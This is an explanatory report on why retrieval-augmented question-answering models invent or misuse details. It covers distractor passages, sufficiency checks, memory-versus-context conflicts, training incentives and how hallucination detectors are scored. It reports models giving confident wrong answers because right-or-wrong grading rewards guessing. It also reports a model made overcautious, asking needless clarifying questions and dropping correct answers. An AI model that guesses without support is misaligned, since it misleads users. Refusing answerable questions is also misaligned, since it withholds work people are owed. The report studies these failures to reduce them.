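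A related passage is riskiest when the model can easily mistake it for an answer to the question itself. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of distractors. The least distracting kind only covered a related topic, such as a passage giving the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asked for Lincoln's. Passages that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer ("may have been") misled the models more. A date is apparently less misleading when the passage makes plain that it belongs to someone else.

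Financial statements from neighbouring years are easy to confuse because they share their layout and headings and differ mainly in the date. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test that the software company Seekr published in November 2026. Seekr asked two open models 80 questions from US Treasury financial statements under three conditions.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
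|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement with similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The second row is the clearest evidence because the correct statement was always present. Llama's drop amounts to eight more wrong answers on 80 questions, and Qwen's to four, which is small enough to be chance. The drop is far larger in the third row, and Seekr attributes most of it to the search step selecting the wrong year's statement. Sugue does not report how many questions the models declined in that condition, so the third row's percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

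Seekr traced the errors in the second condition with attribution, a method for estimating which source shaped an answer. It has a commercial interest in this method, as *Context attribution* describes a feature of Seekr's product for identifying which retrieved sources influenced a response. The accuracy figures do not depend on attribution. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may perform differently.

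### Whether current models abstain

Most newer models do well when a figure is missing from the passage, as the HALC-Bench scores show. They have more trouble when a neighbouring figure could take its place. Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to The Decoder, adding a single similar but incorrect statement noticeably lowered their success rates. Claude models often declined to answer, while GPT models tended to give a plausible wrong answer.

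In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in October 2026 with questions about Indian mutual funds. A lookup tool returned one record with a vague field name and a figure for a different quantity from the one requested. One question asked for a fund category's net inflow, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The record contained only a field called "growth" with the value 84,955, which was the month's change in total assets. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), but the true figure was 29,329 crore.

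Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 in the vague condition. When the tool instead returned every candidate figure with a clear label, they gave 7 wrong answers. The team then tested five more models in the vague condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three small open models were each wrong on at least 99 of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on 38, and it mostly pointed out the gap or asked the user what they meant.

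This is a large improvement for one model, but 38 of 126 is still 30%, so the model does not abstain reliably. The test is also narrow, because it used database records instead of prose passages and the prompt told the models to use any data they received. Removing that instruction did not reduce the mislabelled figures. In a separate test with only two questions, models could look up facts about the investor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found the missing fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that search agents can still go wrong when the documents are entirely true but answer a related but different question.

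Clearer labels help mainly when the record is about the wrong subject. Yadav and colleagues renamed the vague fields for three small models so that each name described what its figure measured. When the record was about a different company, fund or method, mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 of 54. When it held a quantity closely related to the right one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the number barely changed, from 59 to 57 of 72. This fits the finding of Amiraz and colleagues that passages about a plainly different subject distract least. The BNA advertisement also contains a closely related figure. Its text makes clear that the rate is the company's own, but both the editor and AnswerBART used it.

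### A sufficiency check

The prompt that Joren and colleagues published has a model list the smaller questions that someone would need to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the main question and any arithmetic. The model answers each of these from the passages, writes an explanation, and only then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The prompt also states the date of the question, which matters for prices and office-holders. Yadav and colleagues tested a similar prompt that makes a model state what the question asks for and what each figure measures before it answers. Combined, the two give a check that a person can also do by hand, preferably before reading the model's answer:

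1. Write down what a complete answer must specify, such as the exact thing, the quantity and its unit, the place, the provider and the date.
2. For each name or figure in the passage that could serve as the answer, write down what it refers to in the passage.
3. Compare the two, using no link between facts that the passages lack.
4. Decide whether the passage answers the question, answers only a narrower one, or does not answer it.

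Applied to AnswerBART's published examples, the check separates failures of the passage from failures of the model:

| Question | What the passage offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines that fly to Flagstaff | The only commercial airline serving the town | Answers the question, as of the passage's date |
| Where neon occurs in nature | The Earth's atmosphere, in trace amounts | Answers the question |
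| Calories in a McDonald's salad | A figure for a chicken salad without dressing | Answers a narrower question |
| Cost of parking at BNA | One company's off-site rate and the price of on-site valet parking | Answers a narrower question |

In the first two cases the model had the information it needed, so better retrieval would not have helped. The last two call for a qualified answer that names the kind of salad or the company. A yes-or-no check cannot indicate that a passage supports only a qualified answer, so it would either reject a useful passage or allow the figure to be given without its qualification.

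Joren and colleagues also automated the check with a smaller model, FLAMe. It could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so they split the context into pieces and called the whole context sufficient if any single piece was. This rule misses answers that combine facts from two pieces. The prompt they published for FLAMe also reverses the definitions of its two labels, describing "sufficient" as not sufficient, so anyone using it has to swap them first.

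### The cost of abstaining too often

The simplest policy is to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient. How many correct answers this loses depends on the model. The human-labelled set of Joren and colleagues has 52 questions with insufficient context. On these, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 21 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, so abstaining would have prevented 21 errors and lost 5 correct answers. GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones, so abstaining would have removed more correct answers than errors. The loss can be larger on other questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts, GPT-4o answered 59.5% correctly even when the automatic check found the context insufficient.

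Abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly makes a general assistant less useful. This matters less for a system that presents its passages as evidence, because the passages did not support those correct answers. Joren and colleagues had general assistants in mind and proposed a compromise that combines the sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%, though for Gemma 27B on one dataset the sufficiency verdict added nothing.

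A model can also become too cautious. Yadav and colleagues tried their prompt on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, with 53 of the vague records. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. It also asked in 21 of 53 cases where clearly labelled data had already settled the matter. They calculate that the prompt is worth using only if an unnecessary question is between about half as bad as a wrong answer and about as bad. If unnecessary questions are less harmful than that, always asking is better, and if they are more harmful, it is better not to use the prompt. They conclude that the prompt needs a rule letting the model answer when the data match the question.

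Training has not been a reliable way to find the balance. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On Musique, a set of multi-step questions, the trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, compared with 11.8% for the original, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Amiraz and colleagues had more success training models to resist distractors, but they rewarded the correct answer even when none of the passages contained it. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on such questions in one dataset rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Those extra answers are true, but the passages do not support them, so this training is poorly suited to a system that has to show its evidence.

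## Finding where an invented detail came from

The passage about Flagstaff names the airline, so AnswerBART's input contained the information needed to answer the question. The model still added "Florida", which does not appear in the published passage. The first step in tracing such a case is to search everything the model received, because another retrieved passage may contain the word. If none does, the word came from something the model learned in training, perhaps triggered by the wording of the question.

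AnswerBART produced the right type of word, a US state, but the wrong state. It cannot simply have recalled where Flagstaff is, because then it would have written "Arizona". The passage also mentions Phoenix, which should have helped.

The question ends with "flagstaff flg", where FLG is the airport's code. In a search query, the letters after a city's name are often a state abbreviation, as in "albany mn population", and FL stands for Florida, so AnswerBART may have read "flg" as the state. The parking answer fits the same pattern. That query contained "bna", the passage gave only the name Nashville, and AnswerBART wrote the name of a different airport beginning with B. Peshterliev and colleagues list expanded abbreviations and added states as separate habits, but the state added in the Flagstaff answer may itself be an expanded abbreviation. This is a guess from two examples, though it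 would be easy to test.

### Memory against the passage

Researchers alter the retrieved passage to find out whether a model answers from it or from memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions a model had answered correctly, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type, and asked again. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" after the team changed "Germany" to "Taiwan".

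The model was T5, which is similar in design to BART. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, kept the original answer for up to 20% of the altered passages. A version trained on news stories kept it for up to 75%. Longpre and colleagues summarise the behaviour as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It also rose when the team trained the model on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often and so do less to train the model to rely on the text.

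Many answers matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these and found that 19 were invented and did not appear in the passage. In one example, they altered a passage to give the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile". The model had earlier given the correct meaning, "The Crazy Chicken", but now answered "the oiled bird". An invented detail therefore need not be something the model memorized, and "Florida" may be another example.

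Training can remove some of a model's reliance on memory. When the team added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

The number of passages in training matters too. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the substitution with a model that reads up to 100 passages at once. When they altered the answer in every passage, the model trained on 100 passages gave the original answer only 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions. Almost all of these remaining cases came from the final round of training on questions and answers. The memorisation ratio was 4.1% when the original answer had appeared in that training data and 0.5% when it had not.

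### What newer models do

Current models usually follow a passage that contradicts their own knowledge. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. In the middle column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the last column, which covers 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge instead of the document.

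| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. The instructions in a system's prompt therefore affect how much the model relies on its memory, so anyone investigating an invented detail needs to see that prompt.

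These rates overstate how often the models gave up something they knew. Without any document, they answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects. The comparison with older models also overstates how much of those models' failure memory explains. Jeripity Venkata reports that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time. But Chen, Zhang and Choi list 47% of answers as following the altered passage and 17% as keeping the original answer, leaving 36% that did neither.

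Smaller open models vary much more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements of the form "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. On average the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time, and larger models did so more often. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, so a result from a single wording is weak evidence about a model.

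Memory can also interfere when the model has to reason from a document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards half, and partly recovered when every name was replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed this pattern too. Mixed documents seem to be hardest because they make unfamiliar claims about the familiar names that remain.

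### When the passage is silent

Most of these experiments create a conflict, but the Flagstaff passage contains none. AnswerBART took the airline from the passage, then added a state, though the passage named none. A model that follows 99% of contradicting sentences could still do this, because following what a passage states is a different ability from not filling in what it omits.

The best evidence on gaps in the passages comes from another part of the work by Chen, Zhang and Choi, who counted how often their model wrote an answer that appeared in none of its 100 passages. On Natural Questions, this happened for 1.7% of questions when the passages contained the reference answer and 17.1% when they did not. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the shares were 2.9% and 30.4%. Unsupported answers were thus about ten times as common when the passages lacked the reference answer. About four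 in five of the unsupported answers in those cases did not match the reference answer, so most were probably wrong.

Those were whole answers of a few words, whereas "Florida" was added to an answer that was otherwise complete. The form of the answer may explain the addition. "US Airway Express" has no place for a state, but a full sentence has to mention the destination, and American English often follows a city's name with its state. The decisive error may therefore have been the comma after "Flagstaff", because once the model had written it, the sentence could no longer end there and a state was by far the most likely continuation.

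### Unsupported details in the training answers

A model may add details because the answers it learned from contain added details. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three datasets of conversations in which people were meant to base their replies on a given text. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each dataset and found unsupported material in 62.0% of those from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat. Much of this was harmless in ordinary conversation, since more than half of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, but people also added facts that the text did not contain.

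Models trained on these conversations mostly did worse than the people. DoHA, which like AnswerBART is built on BART, produced unsupported material in 68.5% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, 72.5% on CMU-DoG and 78.0% on TopicalChat. CTRL was trained with extra signals that steered it towards supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, only 36.0% of its replies contained unsupported material, but another 42.0% were supported and unhelpful, often because they copied the text without responding to the conversation.

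These figures are consistent with models learning the habit from their data, but they don't prove it. Dziri and colleagues did not compare their models with one trained only on supported replies, and they list other possible causes, including randomness in how the model picks words.

Bajaj and colleagues set stricter rules for MS MARCO, allowing editors to use only the passages. The risk comes from a later step, when editors rewrote some answers so they would make sense on their own. An editor with "Flagstaff" in the answer might add "Arizona", and a model trained on many such answers would learn to add a state whether or not the passage gives one. This is a hypothesis, as neither Bajaj and colleagues nor Peshterliev and colleagues report how many rewritten answers contain details missing from the passages.

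The few published examples don't suggest that the model learned to invent details from unsupported training answers. The reference answer about Flagstaff has no state, and the one about parking leaves "BNA" as it is. But the model may also learn to invent details from supported answers. Suppose a passage contains "Albany, Minnesota" and the editor copies the full name into the answer. That answer is completely supported, but it still teaches the model to write a city followed by a state. The model may then add a state even when a passage gives only the city.

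The training objective would do little to discourage this. AnswerBART learned by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next word of the human answer:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$$

This formula does not account for whether the passages support a word. Raising the probability of a state's name after a city lowers the loss wherever the human answers include one, and the loss penalizes a wrong state no more than any other wrong word.

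Peshterliev and colleagues trained the smaller AnswerBART first on full-sentence answers alone and then on a mixture that included many short answers, which tend to use words from the passage. When the model was given the correct passage, the share of its answers that the passage entails rose from 93.9% to 94.6%. They conclude that the model learns to copy from the passage by training on the short answers. The gain is small, about 86 of the 12,467 test answers, and the mixture also contained far more training data, which could itself have raised the share.

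The team's copying mechanism did not add to this gain. With it, the share fell to 94.3%. Adding a penalty for not using it raised the share to 94.5%, which was no better than the mixture alone. A copying mechanism makes it easier for the model to reproduce "Flagstaff" but does not stop it from continuing with "Florida".

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general explanation, with separate arguments for the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model's rate of errors when writing satisfies

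$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a judge of validity, $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For facts with many possible wrong values, the last two terms are usually small. The model must then make errors when writing if it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones.

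The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument doesn't fit Flagstaff's location well, because a great deal of text mentions it. A small model may still have learned it badly, which the paper treats as a separate source of error.

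The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers judge the result largely by benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Under this scoring, a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

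They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is correct with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Training experiments support the argument about grading. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained models on Natural Questions with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Accuracy rose, but the models stopped abstaining altogether. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

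Kalai and colleagues point out that even with retrieval, right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question are correct. A fixed reward would be the same even when the model could have answered correctly from the evidence. The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across two models and three datasets.

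The argument explains much less about a case like Flagstaff. The passage contained the answer, so abstaining would have been wrong, and the choice was between stopping after "Flagstaff" and adding a state. A grader who checks only the airline would give both answers the same mark. Adding a state would raise the score only if graders prefer longer or more specific answers and don't check the extra details. AnswerBART's developers also trained it to reproduce human answers, including "No Answer Present", and did not reward it for correct guesses. The incentive to guess is therefore an unlikely cause of "Florida", though it is a plausible cause of invented answers in newer assistants.

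### Recognising a familiar name

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity. In work published in 2025, Ferrando and colleagues identified signals in Google's Gemma models that respond to whether the model recognises a name and affect whether it answers or declines. Strengthening the signal for a known name made a model more likely to invent facts about someone it did not know. Strengthening the signal for an unknown name made it decline questions it could have answered.

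Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, which maps how internal signals influence one another, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions about a named person, but recognising the name suppresses that default. The risk comes when the model recognises the name but doesn't know the requested fact, because it can then invent a plausible answer instead of declining.

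Models can answer questions even about names they should not recognise. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented people, companies and places, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. A model answered "United States" when asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in.

Lu and colleagues suspect that some relations make this easy. Inside a model, a long list of numbers represents each name. For some relations, one simple formula converts the numbers for any subject into a good approximation of those for its answer:

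$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

Here $s$ represents the subject, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted representation of the answer, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every subject. A formula that produces a country for any landmark will also produce a country for an invented landmark. The models invented answers more often for relations that such a formula fitted better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The relation between landmarks and countries was one of those it fitted well.

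A city and its state are a similar pair, so this could explain how a model produces a state when it has not learned the right one. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the questions came without passages. The models were also told to answer with a single short phrase, which may have made them less likely to decline. For answers written from passages, the detector ReDeEP uses internal signals of copying and stored knowledge. It is unknown whether any such mechanism operated in AnswerBART.

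### Tests that separate the causes

Someone who can run the model again can narrow down the source of a detail by changing one part of the input at a time. For the Flagstaff answer, four changes would be informative:

| Change | If "Florida" remains | If "Florida" disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | The question or the model's memory is enough to produce it | The passage contributed, or the model now abstains |
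| Delete the code FLG from the question and the passage | The code was not necessary | The code was probably the cue |
| Replace Flagstaff with an invented town | The model adds this state whatever the town | The name Flagstaff played a part |
| Add "Arizona" after Flagstaff in the passage | The model overrides its passage | The gap in the passage allowed the error |

**Removing the passage** may lead a model trained like AnswerBART to write "No Answer Present". It is better to give the model the start of the sentence, "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff,", and compare the probabilities of "Florida" and "Arizona" as the next word, with and without the passage. If "Arizona" is more likely without the passage, the model had the right association and something in the input overrode it. It also helps to check the probability of a comma after "Flagstaff", which indicates how strongly the model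 tends to add a state.

This baseline also prevents a common mistake in substitution tests. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never gave the correct author of a book when a false statement contradicted it. The models seemed to be following the text faithfully, but they could not name the authors without the false statement either, so they had no memorised answer for it to override.

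**Swapping the entity** works best with several replacements, both invented and real. If the model also puts an invented town in Florida, it is adding a default state, and the name Flagstaff has little to do with it. If the state changes with the town, the town's name influences which state the model adds. If the model writes the correct state for a real town such as Tucson but the wrong one for Flagstaff, it has a gap in its knowledge as well as a habit of adding states.

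**Resampling** means asking the same question many times with some randomness in word choice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and received three different wrong dates. Such scattered answers suggest that the model has no firm association for the fact. If "Florida" came back every time, a learned association or a cue such as "flg" would be more likely, but the repetition would not make the detail true. A few samples can mislead, since a detail that the model writes one time in ten will be missing from all ten independent samples about 35% of the time.

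Wording can change the result a lot, so each test should use several versions of the question. The other passages should stay the same throughout, because a distracting passage can introduce its own error.

None of these tests shows which stage of training created a habit. The direct way to check the MS MARCO hypothesis is to search the 182,669 rewritten answers for cities followed by a state and count how often the passages lack that state. A stronger test would be to remove those answers, retrain the model and see whether it still adds states. The effect of post-training is easier to examine when a developer releases versions of a model from before and after it. Fouilhé and colleagues compared such versions and found that the effect had no consistent direction. Post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points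 in the Ministral-3 Instruct models.

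## Scoring a detector against human labels

Rerunning the model with altered inputs is practical only for answers that someone already suspects. Finding suspect answers among thousands requires a detector, which is any automatic method that flags unsupported answers or spans. Researchers measure a detector's mistakes by running it on answers that people have already labelled and comparing its flags with their labels.

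The detector is meant to find invented details, so "unsupported" is the positive class. The detector can catch an unsupported answer or miss it, and it can accept a supported answer or wrongly flag it. The usual measures are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

### AnswerBART's check on 100 answers

Peshterliev and colleagues tested their entailment model on 100 random AnswerBART answers, each written from the correct passage. People labeled 90 answers as supported, and the model labeled 94 as supported. The human and model labels matched on 90 of the 100 answers, which the team calls a high level of agreement.

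The paper does not give the four counts, but they can be worked out from these totals. Let $a$ be the number of answers that both the people and the model flagged as unsupported. People flagged 10 answers, so the model missed $10 - a$. The model flagged 6, so $6 - a$ of its flags were false alarms. The misses and false alarms make up the 10 disagreements, which gives $16 - 2a = 10$ and $a = 3$.

| | Model: unsupported | Model: supported | Total |
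|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsupported | 3 caught | 7 missed | 10 |
| People: supported | 3 false alarms | 87 accepted | 90 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the detector's verdict matches the human label, here 90%. Papers call it accuracy when they treat the human label as the truth. It is a poor measure of a detector when most answers are supported, because a detector that accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with the human labels on 90% of them here.

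Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught} + \text{missed}} = \frac{3}{10} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{3}{6}$$

So the entailment model overlooked seven of every ten unsupported answers, and half of its flags were wrong. Either measure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Flagging everything brings recall to 100%, and flagging only the most blatant case may bring precision to 100%. F1 combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

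$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{6}{16} \approx 0.38$$

F1 depends on which class the researcher chose to look for. If that class were "supported", the same 100 verdicts would give an F1 of 0.95. If a paper reports a high F1 without naming the class, the score may measure how well its detector recognises supported answers.

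Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two judges who hand out their verdicts at random but in the same proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.94 + 0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.852$, so kappa is $0.048 / 0.148$, or about 0.32. A detector that accepted every answer would have a kappa of 0.

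The team also checked answers against the human reference answer, counting an answer as correct if it and the reference entail each other. The model judged 65 of the 100 correct and people judged 69 correct, with 94% agreement. (This must mean agreement with the human verdicts. The paper's sentence seems to compare this check with the passage check, but those two checks could have agreed on at most 71 answers.) The same algebra gives 30 incorrect answers caught, 1 missed and 5 false alarms.

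| Measure | Check against the passage | Check against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement from accepting every answer | 90% | 69% |
| Recall | 30% | 97% |
| Precision | 50% | 86% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The agreement rates differ by only four points, but one check works well and the other hardly works. Comparing two short sentences is probably easier than comparing a sentence with a passage. The incorrect answers were also three times as common as the unsupported ones.

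The entailment model classified 6% of these AnswerBART answers as unsupported, while people found 10%. AnswerBART's published error rate of 3 to 4% comes from the same model, so it is probably too low, both because the model undercounts unsupported answers and because of how it treats multiple passages.

These results come from only ten unsupported answers, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Peshterliev and colleagues attribute every disagreement to the entailment model, but they don't report how many people judged each answer or how often the judges agreed.

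### Scores, thresholds and spans

Many detectors return a score and need a threshold above which an answer counts as unsupported. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a detector that gives only yes or no, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of supported answers it accepts.

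AUROC does not depend on how common unsupported answers are, but F1 does. If a share $p$ of the answers is unsupported, flagging all of them gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.18 when 10% are unsupported and 0.67 when half are. A detector with an F1 of 0.6 is therefore much better than flagging every answer in the first case, but worse in the second.

A detector can score a higher F1 on one dataset than on another only because unsupported answers are more common there. Chen and colleagues tested a prompted judge model that scored 0.694 on TRIVIA+ and 0.617 on RAGTruth's question-answering data, although it separated supported from unsupported answers less well on TRIVIA+. It caught 82% of the unsupported answers there, against 86% on RAGTruth, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of supported answers, against 20%. Its AUROC was also lower, at 0.766 against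 0.825. Its F1 was higher only because unsupported answers are about twice as common in the TRIVIA+ test data.

The same problem affects a finding about long passages. Chen and colleagues report that every detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the context exceeded 5,000 characters than when it was under 1,000. But 40% of the answers with short contexts were unfaithful, compared with only 28% of those with long ones. That difference alone lowers the F1 of flagging every answer from 0.57 to 0.43. Long contexts may well be harder, but these F1 figures exaggerate the effect.

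*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors that mark spans by counting characters. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that people also marked, and recall is the share of the people's marked characters that the detector found. Suppose a detector marks the whole of "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida", where people marked only "Florida". Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 7 out of 45, or 16%, and someone correcting the answer by hand would still have to find the wrong word. Counting characters also gives a long unsupported sentence far more weight than a wrong digit, even though the digit may be the more harmful error.

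### How good the human labels are

RAGTruth has some of the most careful labels in the field. Niu and colleagues recruited annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and paid them $25 an hour. Two annotators labeled each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error, and 78.8% of the time on the spans. In the final corpus, 43% of answers have a marked error. If each annotator marked about that share, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83, far higher than the kappa for AnswerBART's entailment model, which had a similar agreement rate.

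Two annotators can agree and still miss the same error. On 408 RAGTruth answers from question answering and summarisation, a later annotation round raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Blue Guardrails published the new labels as *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++. Yu and colleagues credit them to a 2025 post by Miriam Kümmel on the company's blog and describe the method only as independent review by two annotators.

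A tenfold rise is hard to interpret without more detail. The count can rise without any new errors in the answers if annotators split one long span into several or apply a stricter rule about inferences. Yu and colleagues don't report which rules the annotators followed, or whether software proposed the spans first. This matters because Blue Guardrails sells a detector, and detectors tend to score better against labels that began as the output of a similar detector.

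Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger part of the corpus. A language model first audited 2,675 answers and disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. The new labels, called RAGTruth-Enhance, mark errors in 1.68 times as many answers as the original labels, and mark 3.1 times as many spans. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the answers now labelled as having an error. These figures imply that the share of answers with an error rose from a little over a third to about 60%.

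The researchers left the other 1,129 answers unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct. One mistake in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. The reviewers mainly checked the places a language model had flagged, and an error that both the auditor and the original annotators missed would be found only if it happened to be in that sample.

The kinds of error they added suggest that the original annotators both overlooked errors and applied a different standard:

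| Kind of newly marked span | Share of 3,540 |
|---|---|
| Generalisation beyond the source | 38.6% |
| Inconsistent number or logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Detail apparently from the model's memory | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Generalisations and inferences make up more than half, and RAGTruth's own rules were unclear about inferences. But the numbers and names are plain oversights. One source reports an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source names a plaintiff as Joe Doe, but the answer has John Doe. Both errors are easy to miss, because 100 is in the source and John Doe is the familiar form.

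When a detector correctly flags an error that the human labels missed, the flag counts as a false alarm, so the detector's precision looks too low. On the original RAGTruth labels, only 48% of the prompted judge's flags were right, according to Chen and colleagues, but some of the other 52% may be real errors that nobody had marked. On RAGTruth++, by contrast, Vectara's detector had a precision of 100% and a recall of 27%. Someone who saw only scores based on the older labels might conclude that detectors mainly raise false alarms, when the bigger problem for some detectors is that they miss errors.

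### What TRIVIA+ shows about annotators

Labeling is hard even for trained annotators. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers over two rounds, with feedback on systematic mistakes. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time.

If annotators made mistakes independently, and each choice were simply right or wrong, two who agreed would be right in

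$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 92\%$$

of cases. The actual figure is a little lower, which suggests that people tend to stumble over the same sentences. Adding more annotators therefore helps less than the arithmetic of independent votes promises.

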